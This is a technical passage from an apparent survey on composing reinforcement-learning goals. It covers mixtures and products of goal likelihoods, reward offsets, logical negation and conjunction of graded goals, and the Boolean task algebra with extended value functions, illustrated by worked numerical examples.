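Adding a constant c to a goal's total reward multiplies that goal's likelihood by exp(c/α) on every path. In a product, this common factor doesn't change the agent's choices. In a mixture, it has the same effect as multiplying the goal's weight by exp(c/α).

For example, dividing all of goal 2's likelihoods by ten subtracts 2.30 from its reward at temperature 1. With equal weights, this gives:

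| Outcome | Goal 1 | Goal 2, divided by ten | Mixture before | Mixture after | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

The products keep their ranking, with B first. A and C were tied in the mixture, but now A scores almost five times as high as C. The agent ends up at A 46 per cent of the time and at C 10 per cent, compared with 28 per cent each before. An agent that drew its goal using the designer's weights would still reach each 28 per cent of the time.

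This assumes the constant applies once per episode. A constant applied at every step makes longer episodes more or less attractive, which can change the choices of even an agent that adds rewards.

The offset is often arbitrary because it doesn't affect an agent with one goal. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) subtracts a constant from the value before exponentiating, and any constant that keeps the likelihoods below one will work. In Todorov's problem of steering a point to a target, the value function includes a constant that doesn't affect the control for a single target. He notes that engineers rarely compute it, but it does affect the blend for several targets.

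Kobayashi and Yoshizawa's method of subtracting the largest reward would give each goal a likelihood of 1 at its best outcome. In the example, this would undo the division by ten. The designer wants this if the factor of ten was an accident of scaling. But if goal 2 really does succeed at most 9 per cent of the time, the subtraction discards that information.

### Removing the bias towards easy goals

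Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have to deal with the same bias. If an agent is pursuing goal k, the probability of a path is P₀(path) Lₖ(path) / Zₖ(start). After observing a path, the probability that the agent was pursuing goal k is therefore proportional to

wₖ Lₖ(path) / Zₖ(start)

Dividing by Zₖ(start) corrects for how easy the goal is. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to decide which task a recorded attempt suits best, so that experience from one task can help train another. In the paper's example, two tasks have rewards of different sizes, and both recorded attempts would go to the easier task if the division didn't assign them to different ones. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) uses the same formula to work out what goal a demonstrator had.

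A designer could also divide each likelihood by Zₖ(start) before mixing. At the start, the blend weights would then equal the designer's weights, and constants added to the rewards would cancel out. The divisor has to stay fixed for the whole episode, because if the agent divided by the current Zₖ(s) at every step, the blend weights would never change and the robot between two charging stations would keep turning back.

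The blend weights don't indicate which goal is the right one. An agent can raise a goal's blend weight just by moving towards it, so treating these weights as beliefs would make the agent's own movements count as evidence. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), which concerns robots that infer their user's goal and help achieve it, warns about a similar feedback loop in which, under certain simplifications, the robot becomes more confident about the goals it already considers likely.

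### Comparing units and levels

Economists have studied a similar problem with people in place of goals. To add people's utilities, we need to compare gains, such as whether one person gains more than another loses. We don't need to compare levels, such as which of them is better off. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that when there are at least three options, ranking them by the sum of utilities is the only rule that meets four conditions:

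- the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two;
- an option ranks higher if it is better for someone and worse for no one;
- it doesn't matter which person has which utility;
- adding a different constant to each person's utilities, or multiplying everyone's by the same positive number, leaves the ranking unchanged.

An equally weighted mixture of goals meets the first three conditions, so by this theorem it must violate the fourth. Dividing by Zₖ(start) removes the dependence on constants but violates the first condition, because the ranking of A and C then also depends on how well each goal is met at B.

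Mixtures are also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) defines full comparability to allow adding the same constant to all utilities and multiplying them all by the same positive number. At a fixed temperature, adding a constant doesn't change a mixture's ranking, but multiplying can change it. Multiplying every reward by ¼ has the same effect on the ranking as raising the temperature from 1 to 4, which puts B ahead of A and C.

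| Rule for ranking outcomes | Changes that leave the ranking the same | What must be comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | a separate constant for each goal; a shared multiplier | units |
| Mixture at a fixed temperature | a shared constant | units and levels, with units also fixed relative to the temperature |
| Maximum of rewards | any shared increasing function | levels |

Even comparable units can be hard to find. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider an agent that is unsure which moral theory to follow. If the agent weights each theory's reward by the theory's probability, a theory gets undue influence when its rewards are larger numbers only because they are in smaller units. One of their solutions divides each theory's Q-values by their typical spread across actions. They also subtract the mean, but note that this doesn't change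 which action scores highest. The subtracted means would matter if the agent mixed exponentiated Q-values instead.

### Preferences that sum to one

Active inference normalises its preference distributions, which cancels the division by ten. This doesn't seem to fully solve the problem of levels, because the level then depends on how finely the designer divides up the outcomes.

Suppose outcome A is finding a cup, and the designer lists red cups and blue cups separately. Colour doesn't matter to either goal, so each version of A keeps A's original likelihoods before normalising.

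| Outcome | Goal 1 before | Goal 2 before | Mixture before | Goal 1 after | Goal 2 after | Mixture after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (each colour after the split) | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Before the split, A and C tie. Afterwards, C scores higher than a cup of either colour, because goal 1's preferences are now spread over two good outcomes while goal 2 still has one. The products stay in the ratio 9:16:9. With continuous outcomes, changing the measurement scale can have the same effect, for instance if the designer normalises over the square of a distance instead of the distance.

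Other rules that compare levels need a reference point too. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a robot treats its designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, then plans for the worst case among several candidate reward functions. If an action has a reward of zero under every candidate, the robot will choose it over an alternative unless the alternative has a positive reward under every candidate. Since the zero point is usually arbitrary, the paper compares three ways of setting it: the starting state, the average behaviour in training, and the logarithm of a normalising constant like Zₖ. The training average worked best in a preliminary test. The paper suggests that this was because the training and test environments were similar, and that the right choice will depend on the situation.

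### Two ways to be uncertain about the goal

Suppose a designer gives goal k a probability of wₖ. The designer can maximise the expected reward, Σₖ wₖrₖ, which as a likelihood is the weighted product Πₖ Lₖ^wₖ. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates a result by Ramachandran and Amir that the best policy for an uncertain reward is the best policy for its mean. The designer can instead average the likelihoods, weighted by wₖ, which gives a mixture called the marginal likelihood.

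By Jensen's inequality, the mixture's reward is never lower than the expected reward. The gap at any outcome is

α log Σₖ wₖ exp(rₖ/α) − Σₖ wₖrₖ = α KL(w ‖ m)

where m contains the posterior weights at that outcome, mₖ = wₖLₖ / Σⱼ wⱼLⱼ. The gap is therefore larger when success at the outcome would reveal more about which goal was drawn. At B both goals have the same likelihood, so the gap is zero. At A the posterior weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the gap is 0.51, which is the logarithm of 0.5/0.3.

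O'Donoghue and colleagues use the same gap to encourage exploration. In their example of an unknown action worth either +2 or −2, averaging the exponentials at temperature 1 raises that action's score from 0 to 1.33, above the known action's reward of 1. Their method, K-learning, uses this kind of average over the agent's beliefs. Its expected total loss in this problem was at most 2.2, compared with 1.5 for the best possible method. The loss from ordinary soft Q-learning grew with the number of actions. Piray also obtains an exploration bonus by conditioning on success when rewards are uncertain. Optimism works here because the agent sees the reward and can revise its beliefs. An agent that never finds out which goal was right can't correct a bad guess this way.

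A mixture suits a designer who would be satisfied by achieving any one of the goals. Doing badly on the others does no harm, and favouring the easier goal is sensible. The weights here represent how much the designer wants each goal to count, not beliefs.

If the designer thinks one of the goals is right but doesn't know which, expected reward is usually the better choice. It favours the compromise B, which isn't terrible for either goal, and it doesn't depend on arbitrary constants. This assumes that the rewards measure what is at stake. If the likelihoods are literal chances of success and only success matters, the mixture is correct even though the designer is uncertain, because the chance of meeting the right goal is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5 at A, compared with 0.4 at B.

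The two cases also differ in whether it is useful to ask which goal is correct. If the designer would be satisfied by any of the goals, there is no correct one to learn. With expected reward, if the agent will learn the correct goal once it is in the left room, the left door is worth log 0.5 after the penalty, more than the right door's log 0.4. Otherwise the left door is worth only log 0.3. Averaging the stored Q-functions overestimates the left door when the agent has to compromise, but gives exactly the correct value when the agent will learn which goal is correct.

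## Negation and other logical operations on graded goals

A constant added to one goal's reward changes a mixture but not a product. It matters even more for negation. Suppose a designer has a goal that succeeds when a vase falls over, and wants a robot to avoid that outcome. The chance of failing at a goal is 1 minus its likelihood. If r is the total reward of a path, the negated goal has the reward

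r_not = α log(1 − exp(r/α))

In the two-door example, goal 2 has likelihoods of 0.1 at A, 0.4 at B and 0.9 at C, so "not goal 2" has 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Negating a goal always reverses its ranking of outcomes, and negating it twice restores the original likelihoods.

### Why negation needs a fixed upper bound

With a single goal, a designer can shift the reward to keep likelihoods at or below 1, as Kandemir and Çelikok do, or use unnormalised weights, as Rawat notes. Neither method works with negation. If we divide goal 2's likelihoods by ten, the likelihoods of its negation become 0.99, 0.96 and 0.91, which are nearly equal. An agent avoiding goal 2 then ends up at C 24 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent before the division. This is almost as often as under the reference policy.

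Bayes' rule explains why. In any state, the reference policy is an average of how the agent would act given success and how it would act given failure:

π₀(a | s) = Z(s) π_success(a | s) + (1 − Z(s)) π_failure(a | s)

If the reference policy rarely meets the goal, Z(s) is small and the failure policy is almost the same as the reference policy. This is sensible if the likelihoods are literal chances of success, because the agent has little to avoid. But if the likelihoods are small because the designer arbitrarily scaled them down by a factor of ten, the negation will unintentionally have almost no effect.

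Lowering the temperature also changes what the negated goal means. With the same rewards and a temperature of 0.1, goal 2's likelihoods are almost zero at A and B and 0.35 at C. Under the negated goal, A and B are then about equally good, and C is only mildly worse.

In *Weber-Fechner Law in Temporal Difference learning derived from Control as Inference* (Takahashi, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), an agent learns by moving towards the success policy and away from the failure policy. The failure policy's probabilities are proportional to π₀ times 1 minus the likelihood of success, so calculating them requires the highest possible reward, which the agent usually doesn't know. Earlier work avoided this problem by taking the temperature to zero, where the extra term disappears. Takahashi and colleagues instead separated rewards from punishments, since punishments can never exceed zero. They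 tested this learning rule, though not an agent pursuing a negated goal, on a real robot hand turning a valve. Their method succeeded in 41 of 50 trials and the conventional one in 35, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Negating a goal and flipping the sign of its reward

A more familiar way to make an agent avoid something is to multiply its reward by −1. This turns a likelihood L into 1/L, which can serve as a weight even though it isn't a probability. Constants cancel out of the resulting policy, so flipping the sign doesn't require an upper bound.

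Negating a goal magnifies reward differences where success is likely and shrinks them where it is unlikely, whereas flipping the sign of the reward preserves their size. At temperature 1, negating goal 2 separates B from C by 1.79 units of reward and A from B by 0.41, while a sign flip gives gaps of 0.81 and 1.39, respectively. A small increase in the original reward lowers the negated reward by that increase times the odds of success, L/(1 − L). This factor is 9 at a likelihood of 0.9 and 0.11 at a likelihood of 0.1.

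Once the original goal is nearly certain to fail, an agent with the negated goal gains little from making failure even more likely. If the sign of the reward is flipped instead, reducing the chance that a vase falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 is worth as much as reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01, so the agent may go to great lengths to protect a vase that is already safe. When the original goal is certain to succeed, negation gives a reward of minus infinity, which acts as a veto, while a sign flip gives a reward of zero.

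Takahashi and colleagues also use something close to a sign flip. For positive rewards, which have a lower bound but no known upper bound, they define the probability of *failure* as an exponential of minus the value. *DROP* (2024) inverts the definition of optimality in the same way. Conditioning on failure then gives the sign-flipped policy, and the probability of success becomes 1 minus the exponential.

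With the logistic likelihood that Piray uses, negating a goal is the same as flipping the sign of its reward, because 1 minus the logistic function of r equals the logistic function of −r.

### Candidates for "both" and "either"

Fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, offers several formulas for "and". *Evaluating AI Group Fairness* (2024) restates a theorem by Mostert and Shields that all continuous versions are locally equivalent to one of three: the product, the minimum, and the Łukasiewicz conjunction, which adds the two values, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. Each has a corresponding formula for "or", which negates both inputs, applies the "and" formula and negates the result.

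Two laws of ordinary logic help compare them. Idempotence requires that "G and G" and "G or G" both equal G. Excluded middle requires that "G or not G" is certain, and its counterpart, non-contradiction, requires that "G and not G" is impossible. The last two columns apply each formula to a goal with a likelihood of 0.4.

| Operation on L₁ and L₂ | A | B | C | G with a copy of G | G with not G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
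| Both: product | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 (breaks law) | 0.24 (breaks law) |
| Both: minimum | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 (keeps law) | 0.4 (breaks law) |
| Both: Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (breaks law) | 0 (keeps law) |
| At least one: L₁ + L₂ − L₁L₂ | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.64 (breaks law) | 0.76 (breaks law) |
| Either: maximum | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 (keeps law) | 0.6 (breaks law) |
| Either: sum, capped at 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 (breaks law) | 1 (keeps law) |
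| Mixture, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 (keeps law) | 0.5 (breaks law) |

None of the formulas keeps both the law of excluded middle and the law of non-contradiction. *Algebraic hierarchy of logics unifying fuzzy logic and quantum logic* (2007) points out that the minimum and maximum break both laws for every value strictly between 0 and 1. *Boolean and ortho fuzzy subset logics* (2014) proves that, under reasonable conditions, a fuzzy logic that keeps either law can't be idempotent.

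If "or" is idempotent, never falls when an input rises, and returns the other input when one is 0, it must be the maximum. Raising the smaller input to match the larger gives the larger value, so the original result can't exceed it. Lowering the smaller input to 0 also gives the larger value, so the original result can't be below it. This conflicts with requiring a goal "or" its negation to have value 1, because if the goal has value 0.4 and its negation 0.6, the maximum is 0.6.

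Mixing is unusual among the listed operations because negating a mixture gives the same result as mixing the negated goals. Negation swaps "and" with "or" but leaves mixing as mixing, so there is no separate "and" and "or" version of it.

If every likelihood is 0 or 1, all the formulas except the mixture obey both laws, which makes an exact algebra of two-valued goals possible.

### Two probabilities don't determine the chance of both

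The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) notes that the probability of "both" can't be written as a function of the two separate probabilities, which is why the formulas disagree. For example, a goal with a likelihood of ½ should give ½ when paired with a copy of itself and 0 when paired with its negation, even though the inputs are ½ and ½ in both cases.

The separate probabilities p and q do set limits, known as the Fréchet bounds:

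max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

max(p, q) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p + q)

These limits are the other formulas in the table. Each formula gives the chance that both goals succeed under a different assumption about how they depend on each other. The product is correct if the goals are independent. The minimum is correct if they succeed together as often as possible, as a goal and its copy do. The Łukasiewicz conjunction is correct if they succeed together as rarely as possible, as with a goal and its negation.

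In the two-door example, the probability that at least one goal succeeds is at least 0.9 at A and at most 0.8 at B, so A is better for "at least one" however the goals depend on each other. The probability that both succeed is between 0 and 0.1 at A and between 0 and 0.4 at B. These ranges overlap, so B's advantage for "both" depends on assuming that the goals are independent.

The independence assumption can matter more with more goals. If ten goals each have a likelihood of 0.9, the chance of meeting all of them could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and independence gives 0.35. If each likelihood is 0.99, the range is only 0.90 to 0.99. The lower limits follow from a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry: the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of its premises' uncertainties.

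Whether this is a problem depends on what a likelihood represents. Dubois and Prade, in *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, distinguish degrees of truth from degrees of uncertainty. Fixed formulas can combine degrees of truth, such as how full a glass is, but they can't handle all the logical operations at once for degrees of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question. *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* adds that a measure of belief that always follows such formulas either reduces to true and false or can express very little. If a robot's likelihoods measure how well it met each goal, the designer can choose the minimum because repeating a goal doesn't change the result, but if they are chances of success, the designer needs to know how the successes are related.

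When the same goal appears twice in a formula, we can correct for the repetition by writing the formula out as a sum of products and replacing any repeated factor L × L with L. "G or not G" then becomes L + (1 − L) − (L − L), which is 1. This correction doesn't work for two goals that are merely similar.

### Which operations survive planning

Todorov's theorem covers weighted sums of desirabilities. The results for logical operations follow from the same linearity by short derivations. In a deterministic, undiscounted problem, desirability is the expected likelihood under the reference policy, so for any action

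Z_not(s, a) = E[1 − L | s, a] = 1 − Z(s, a)

Z_at least one(s, a) = E[L₁ + L₂ − L₁L₂ | s, a] = Z₁(s, a) + Z₂(s, a) − Z₁₂(s, a)

An agent can therefore negate a stored goal exactly, without new learning. To combine two goals into "at least one succeeds", it must also store the function Z₁₂, the chance that both succeed. The table compares the results of applying each formula to the left door's stored values with the results of planning from scratch.

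| Combined goal | From the two stored values | Planned from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Not goal 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both, by product | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| At least one | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Sign of goal 2 flipped (a weight) | 2.0 | 5.6 |

The right door leads to a single outcome, so all the formulas are correct for it. Under the sign flip, the right door's weight is 2.5, and an agent that flipped its stored values would choose that door even though the left one is better. The maximum becomes exact in the low-temperature limit described earlier, but it is not exact at temperature 1.

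Running costs complicate negation. If all tasks share a cost for each step, "not goal 2" should mean incurring that cost and ending somewhere that fails goal 2. The 1 in the formula then becomes the desirability of a task in which every ending succeeds. Suppose the cost of walking to the left room halves every likelihood, so that this desirability is 0.5. If goal 2's stored value is 0.25, its negation is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, not 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

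Failing on a whole path also differs from failing at every step. For the agent that chooses red or blue twice, with the goal of choosing red each time, negating the whole-path goal gives 0.19 for two reds, 0.91 for one of each and 0.99 for two blues, so a single blue is nearly enough. Requiring failure at each step gives 0.01, 0.09 and 0.81. Whole-path negation also requires memory, because the desirability of the next action, 1 − L(past) Z(s, a), depends on earlier choices. The agent picks blue 83 per cent of the time after a red, but only 52 per cent of the time after a blue.

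The result fails for an agent that maximises expected reward minus penalty when outcomes depend on chance. If a coin decides between A and C, the left door's stored desirability for goal 2 is 0.3. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.7 for the negation, but the negation's true value is also 0.3, and its true value for the right door is 0.6. When all reward arrives at the end, the subtraction can only overestimate, because log(1 − exp(x)) is concave. Mixing stored values errs towards underestimates, which are safer.

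### Formulas over many goals

An agent that stores Z₁, Z₂ and Z₁₂ can evaluate any logical formula over two goals. "Goal 1 but not goal 2" is Z₁ − Z₁₂, which gives 0.41 for the left door and 0.24 for the right. "Exactly one" is Z₁ + Z₂ − 2Z₁₂, which gives 0.82 for the left door and 0.48 for the right.

Any logical formula over n goals can be written as a list of the combinations of success and failure that satisfy it. Each combination is a product of terms Lᵢ and 1 − Lⱼ. Expanding these products gives a weighted sum with one joint-success term for each subset of the goals. There are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, so ten goals need up to 1,023 stored functions, which are enough to express about 10³⁰⁸ distinct formulas.

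A single formula never needs that many. The chance of achieving at least one of ten goals is 1 minus the chance that all ten fail, and the agent could learn that one function directly, although this amounts to learning the new task. If there are fewer end states than subsets, the agent can store fewer tasks by storing one per end state, as Saxe and colleagues do, and still cover every formula.

These sums include negative terms. Todorov's theory allows the component functions to be zero or negative as long as their weighted sum is positive at every end state, which makes the sum positive everywhere else too. For exact likelihoods strictly between 0 and 1, any formula that isn't a contradiction meets this condition.

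Errors in learned values can make these calculations fail. At C, "goal 1 but not goal 2" is 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01. If the stored joint value is 0.02 too high, the result is −0.01, and its logarithm is undefined. Todorov's compressed solutions for the disk failed near the boundary for the same reason. Formulas with more subtractions need more accurate stored functions.

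## The Boolean task algebra

When every outcome either meets a goal or fails it, an agent should be able to combine goals exactly with ordinary logic. In *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) showed how to do this with learned value functions. Their method uses ordinary rewards and values, without optimality likelihoods, a temperature or a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

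### Tasks that differ only in their end states

The method applies to a family of tasks in one environment that share states, actions and deterministic transitions. Rewards are not discounted, and every episode finishes in one of a fixed set of end states. Until then, the reward at each step is the same across tasks, usually a small penalty. Each end state gives either a high or a low reward, and the tasks differ only in which end states give the high one.

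Three operations on the end rewards then define new tasks:

r_and = min(r₁, r₂)

r_or = max(r₁, r₂)

r_not = r_high + r_low − r

The last operation reflects a reward about the midpoint between high and low, which swaps the two. With only two reward levels, these operations satisfy all the laws of Boolean algebra, including excluded middle and non-contradiction, which fail for graded goals under the minimum and maximum. At every end state, "M or not M" gives the high reward and "M and not M" gives the low one. Nangue Tasse and colleagues call these the universal task and the empty task. Both laws would fail with a third reward level, because a reward halfway between high and low is its own reflection.

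In this algebra, "and" means that a single end state must satisfy both tasks. An agent told to collect something blue and square has to collect a blue square, not a blue circle and then a beige square.

### Why ordinary value functions cannot support "and"

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the method in a maze called Four Rooms, with an end state at the centre of each room. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, the high reward is 2 and the low reward is −0.1. The task "Top" gives the high reward in the two top rooms, and "Left" gives it in the two left rooms.

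Suppose the agent is 10 steps from the top-left end state, 6 from the top-right, 6 from the bottom-left and 2 from the bottom-right. Its best plan for Top is to go to the top-right end state, which is worth 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Its best plan for Left is the bottom-left end state, also worth 1.4. Only the top-left end state satisfies both tasks, so "Top and Left" is worth 2 − 1.0 = 1.0, but the minimum of the two stored values is 1.4.

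No other formula for combining the two stored values could do better, because an ordinary value function contains only the value of the nearest end state with the high reward. If a longer corridor put the top-left end state 14 steps away, the true value would fall to 0.6, but both stored values would still be 1.4. Averaging the rewards, which Haarnoja and colleagues used as an approximate "and", also changes the task itself, because it gives a reward of 0.95 in rooms that satisfy only one of the two tasks.

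### Extended value functions

The solution is to store a separate value for each end state. An extended reward function takes the intended end state g as an extra input, and penalises the agent for finishing anywhere else:

r̄(s, g, a) = a large penalty, if s is an end state other than g

r̄(s, g, a) = r(s, a), otherwise

The extended Q-function Q̄(s, g, a) is the highest total extended reward the agent can get after taking action a in state s if it intends to finish at g. Taking the maximum over g recovers the ordinary Q-function.

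The penalty must be large enough that the agent never gains by giving up on g. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set it to at least the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards, multiplied by the number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart. The agent then takes the best route to g even in a task where g pays the low reward. Since the running rewards are the same in every task, so is the best route, and the extended Q-function splits into two parts:

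Q̄_M(s, g, a) = G(s, g, a) + r_M(g)

Here G is the total running reward on the way to g, and r_M(g) is what task M pays there. Only the second part depends on the task. (If the agent can't reach g, its extended value is the same in every task.)

Adding the same number to two values doesn't change which is larger, so the minimum and maximum act only on the end rewards. Reflection works too, because (G + r_high) + (G + r_low) − (G + r) equals G + (r_high + r_low − r). This gives the main theorem:

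Q̄_and = min(Q̄₁, Q̄₂)

Q̄_or = max(Q̄₁, Q̄₂)

Q̄_not = Q̄_universal + Q̄_empty − Q̄

The mapping from tasks to their extended Q-functions is a homomorphism, which means that combining two tasks and then solving the result gives the same extended Q-function as solving each task and then combining the solutions.

The table works through the example, using values from the agent's current position.

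| Task | Top-left | Top-right | Bottom-left | Bottom-right | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 | top-right |
| Left | 1.0 | −0.7 | 1.4 | −0.3 | bottom-left |
| Universal | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | bottom-right |
| Empty | −1.1 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 | bottom-right |
| Top and Left | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 | top-left |
| Top or Left | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.3 | top-right or bottom-left |
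| Not Top | −1.1 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 | bottom-right |
| Exactly one of Top and Left | −1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.3 | top-right or bottom-left |
| Neither Top nor Left | −1.1 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 1.8 | bottom-right |

The agent now values "Top and Left" at 1.0 and heads for the top-left room. It can also solve "neither", where the goal is the bottom-right room, even though that room doesn't give the high reward in either of the tasks it learned.

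The low reward is only 2.1 below the high reward, so the agent gets a higher return by finishing in a wrong room than by walking more than 21 extra steps to a right one.

Two-valued rewards are needed for the laws of Boolean algebra, but not for the theorem. In the two-door example, let the combined reward be the minimum of the two goals' rewards. The minimum of the stored ordinary Q-values was −0.11 for the left door, whose true value is −2.30. Extended values keep A and C separate. Behind the left door, A is worth log 0.9 for goal 1 and log 0.1 for goal 2, and C is the reverse, so both minimums are log 0.1. The left door therefore gets its correct value of −2.30, and the agent chooses the right door, which is worth −0.92. *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2025) extended the theory to arbitrary rewards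 by replacing Boolean algebras with lattices, which are more general.

### Experiments with rooms and coloured objects

In Four Rooms, the agent learned the base tasks Top and Left and could then solve all 16 tasks that the four end states allow. In general, K base tasks can produce up to 2^(2^K) tasks, so three could produce 256. To choose the base tasks, a designer gives every end state a different binary label and defines one task for each digit, which gives the high reward at the end states where that digit is 1.

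Learning an extended value function took more samples than learning an ordinary one, by a roughly constant factor, but the method needed fewer base tasks. In a version of the maze with 40 end states, Nangue Tasse and colleagues report learning 7 base tasks, although 6 would have been enough to give each end state its own binary label. The earlier method of van Niekerk and colleagues, which supports only "or", needed 40 base tasks.

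They also used the object-collecting video game from that earlier work. They trained one neural network to collect blue objects and another to collect squares. Without further training, the agent could collect objects that were blue or square, blue and square, or exactly one of the two. They measured its average returns over 1,000 episodes per task.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also relaxed the theorem's conditions in further Four Rooms tests. They added rewards for being near an end state, let different tasks end in different places, and made the agent sometimes slip in the wrong direction. Most of the composed policies were still optimal or very close to it over 100,000 episodes.

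### Two learned functions are enough

Each end state's column in the table above contains only two different numbers. The top-right room is worth 1.4 in every task where it pays the high reward and −0.7 in the others. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) prove in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that this always happens. For each end state, a task's extended Q-function equals the universal task's if the end state pays the high reward in that task, and the empty task's if it doesn't.

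An agent therefore needs to learn only those two functions, however many end states there are. To solve a task, it lists the end states that give the high reward, takes their values from the universal function, and takes the values of the rest from the empty function. "And" becomes the intersection of two lists, "or" becomes their union, and "not" becomes the end states missing from a list. Any two tasks can replace the universal and empty ones if each end state gives the high reward in exactly one of them, as with Top and "not Top".

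Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof credit Nangue Tasse and colleagues with noticing this collapse in a 2022 paper, which did not explain how it simplifies composition. The original method learns the universal and empty functions, which it needs for "not", and roughly log₂ n base tasks for n end states. It then applies the minimum, maximum and reflection to every stored value. The new method replaces this arithmetic with set operations and copying.

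In mazes with 4, 8 and 16 end states, the original method learned 4, 5 and 6 functions respectively, while the new one always learned 2. Given the same training per function, the two-function method earned higher returns early on, and both methods eventually became optimal. Composition was also faster with two functions, and this advantage grew with the number of end states.

The early difference probably comes from errors in partly trained functions. An end state's universal value should never be below its empty value, but it can be before training finishes. The minimum and maximum may then take some values from one function and some from the other, giving a mixture that matches no real task. Copying all of an end state's values from one function avoids this.

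The result was less clear in the video game. The original method, which trained four networks, needed fewer training steps per network to reach a good policy, but the two-function method needed fewer steps across all networks. The final returns were similar. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's comparison used three training runs and five tasks.

### What the algebra adds to learning to reach goals

In every column of the table, the universal value exceeds the empty value by 2.1, the difference between the two end rewards. This follows from the formula Q̄ = G + r. Wherever the agent can still reach an end state, a designer who knows the rewards can therefore calculate either function from the other. The agent needs to learn only one function, G, which is the reward accumulated on the way to each end state.

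Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning aims to learn G by training an agent to reach whichever end state it is given. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compare extended value functions to a 1993 method by Kaelbling that learns the distance to every goal, and say theirs differ by using task-dependent rewards. The collapse shows that this difference is small, since a task contributes just one number per end state. An agent that knows G can add each end state's reward to the penalty for getting there and head for the end state with the best total.

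This also explains why there are so many tasks. With 40 end states, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to choose which ones give the high reward. Any agent that can reach each end state on request can solve all of these tasks, even if it hasn't learned any base tasks.

Here too, composition is exact for any function f of the end rewards, not only the minimum and maximum. The extended Q-function is G(s, g, a) + f(r₁(g), r₂(g)), where f could also be a sum, a product or a log-sum-exp. Composition is exact because the method stores a value for each end state, as the task library of Saxe and colleagues does.

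The algebra still gives designers a precise way to specify tasks, and the theorem gives the conditions under which the resulting policy is optimal. Separately learned tasks can also supply information that the two-function method assumes is available. The network for blue objects takes an image of the intended object as input, so it learns which images show blue objects as it learns its task. An agent with only the universal and empty functions needs someone to tell it which objects are blue. But it could get this information more easily by recording the reward it receives at each end state, without learning any more routes.

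### What random transitions change

If the agent's movements are partly random, it may not finish at the end state it chose. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested this by making the agent move in one of the other three directions with probability p. They varied p from 0 to 0.5 and retrained all the functions for each value. Both methods stayed close to the best possible return when p was low. When p was high, both fell below it, and the original method fell further.

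The table shows how much more the two-function method earned per episode in the maze with 16 end states. The rows group tasks by the percentage of terms in the task's formula that contained a "not".

| Terms with "not" | Observations | No slips | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5 | 0.044 | 0.012 | 0.200 |
| 20–40% | 146 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.509 |
| 40–60% | 1,497 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.846 |
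| 60–80% | 184 | 0.030 | 0.073 | 1.343 |
| 80–100% | 7 | 0.035 | 0.183 | 2.343 |

At p = 0.5, the advantage grew steadily with the share of negated terms. The top and bottom rows contain very few observations, but the three middle rows show the same trend. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suggest that reflection causes this trend, because it combines three learned functions and so can combine their errors. The advantage disappeared in the video game, where only one of the five tasks used a "not".

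These mazes are a mild test of how well the method handles randomness, because the agent ends an episode by choosing a "stay" action, which never slips. Slips on other actions can lengthen its route, but they can't make it finish in the wrong room.

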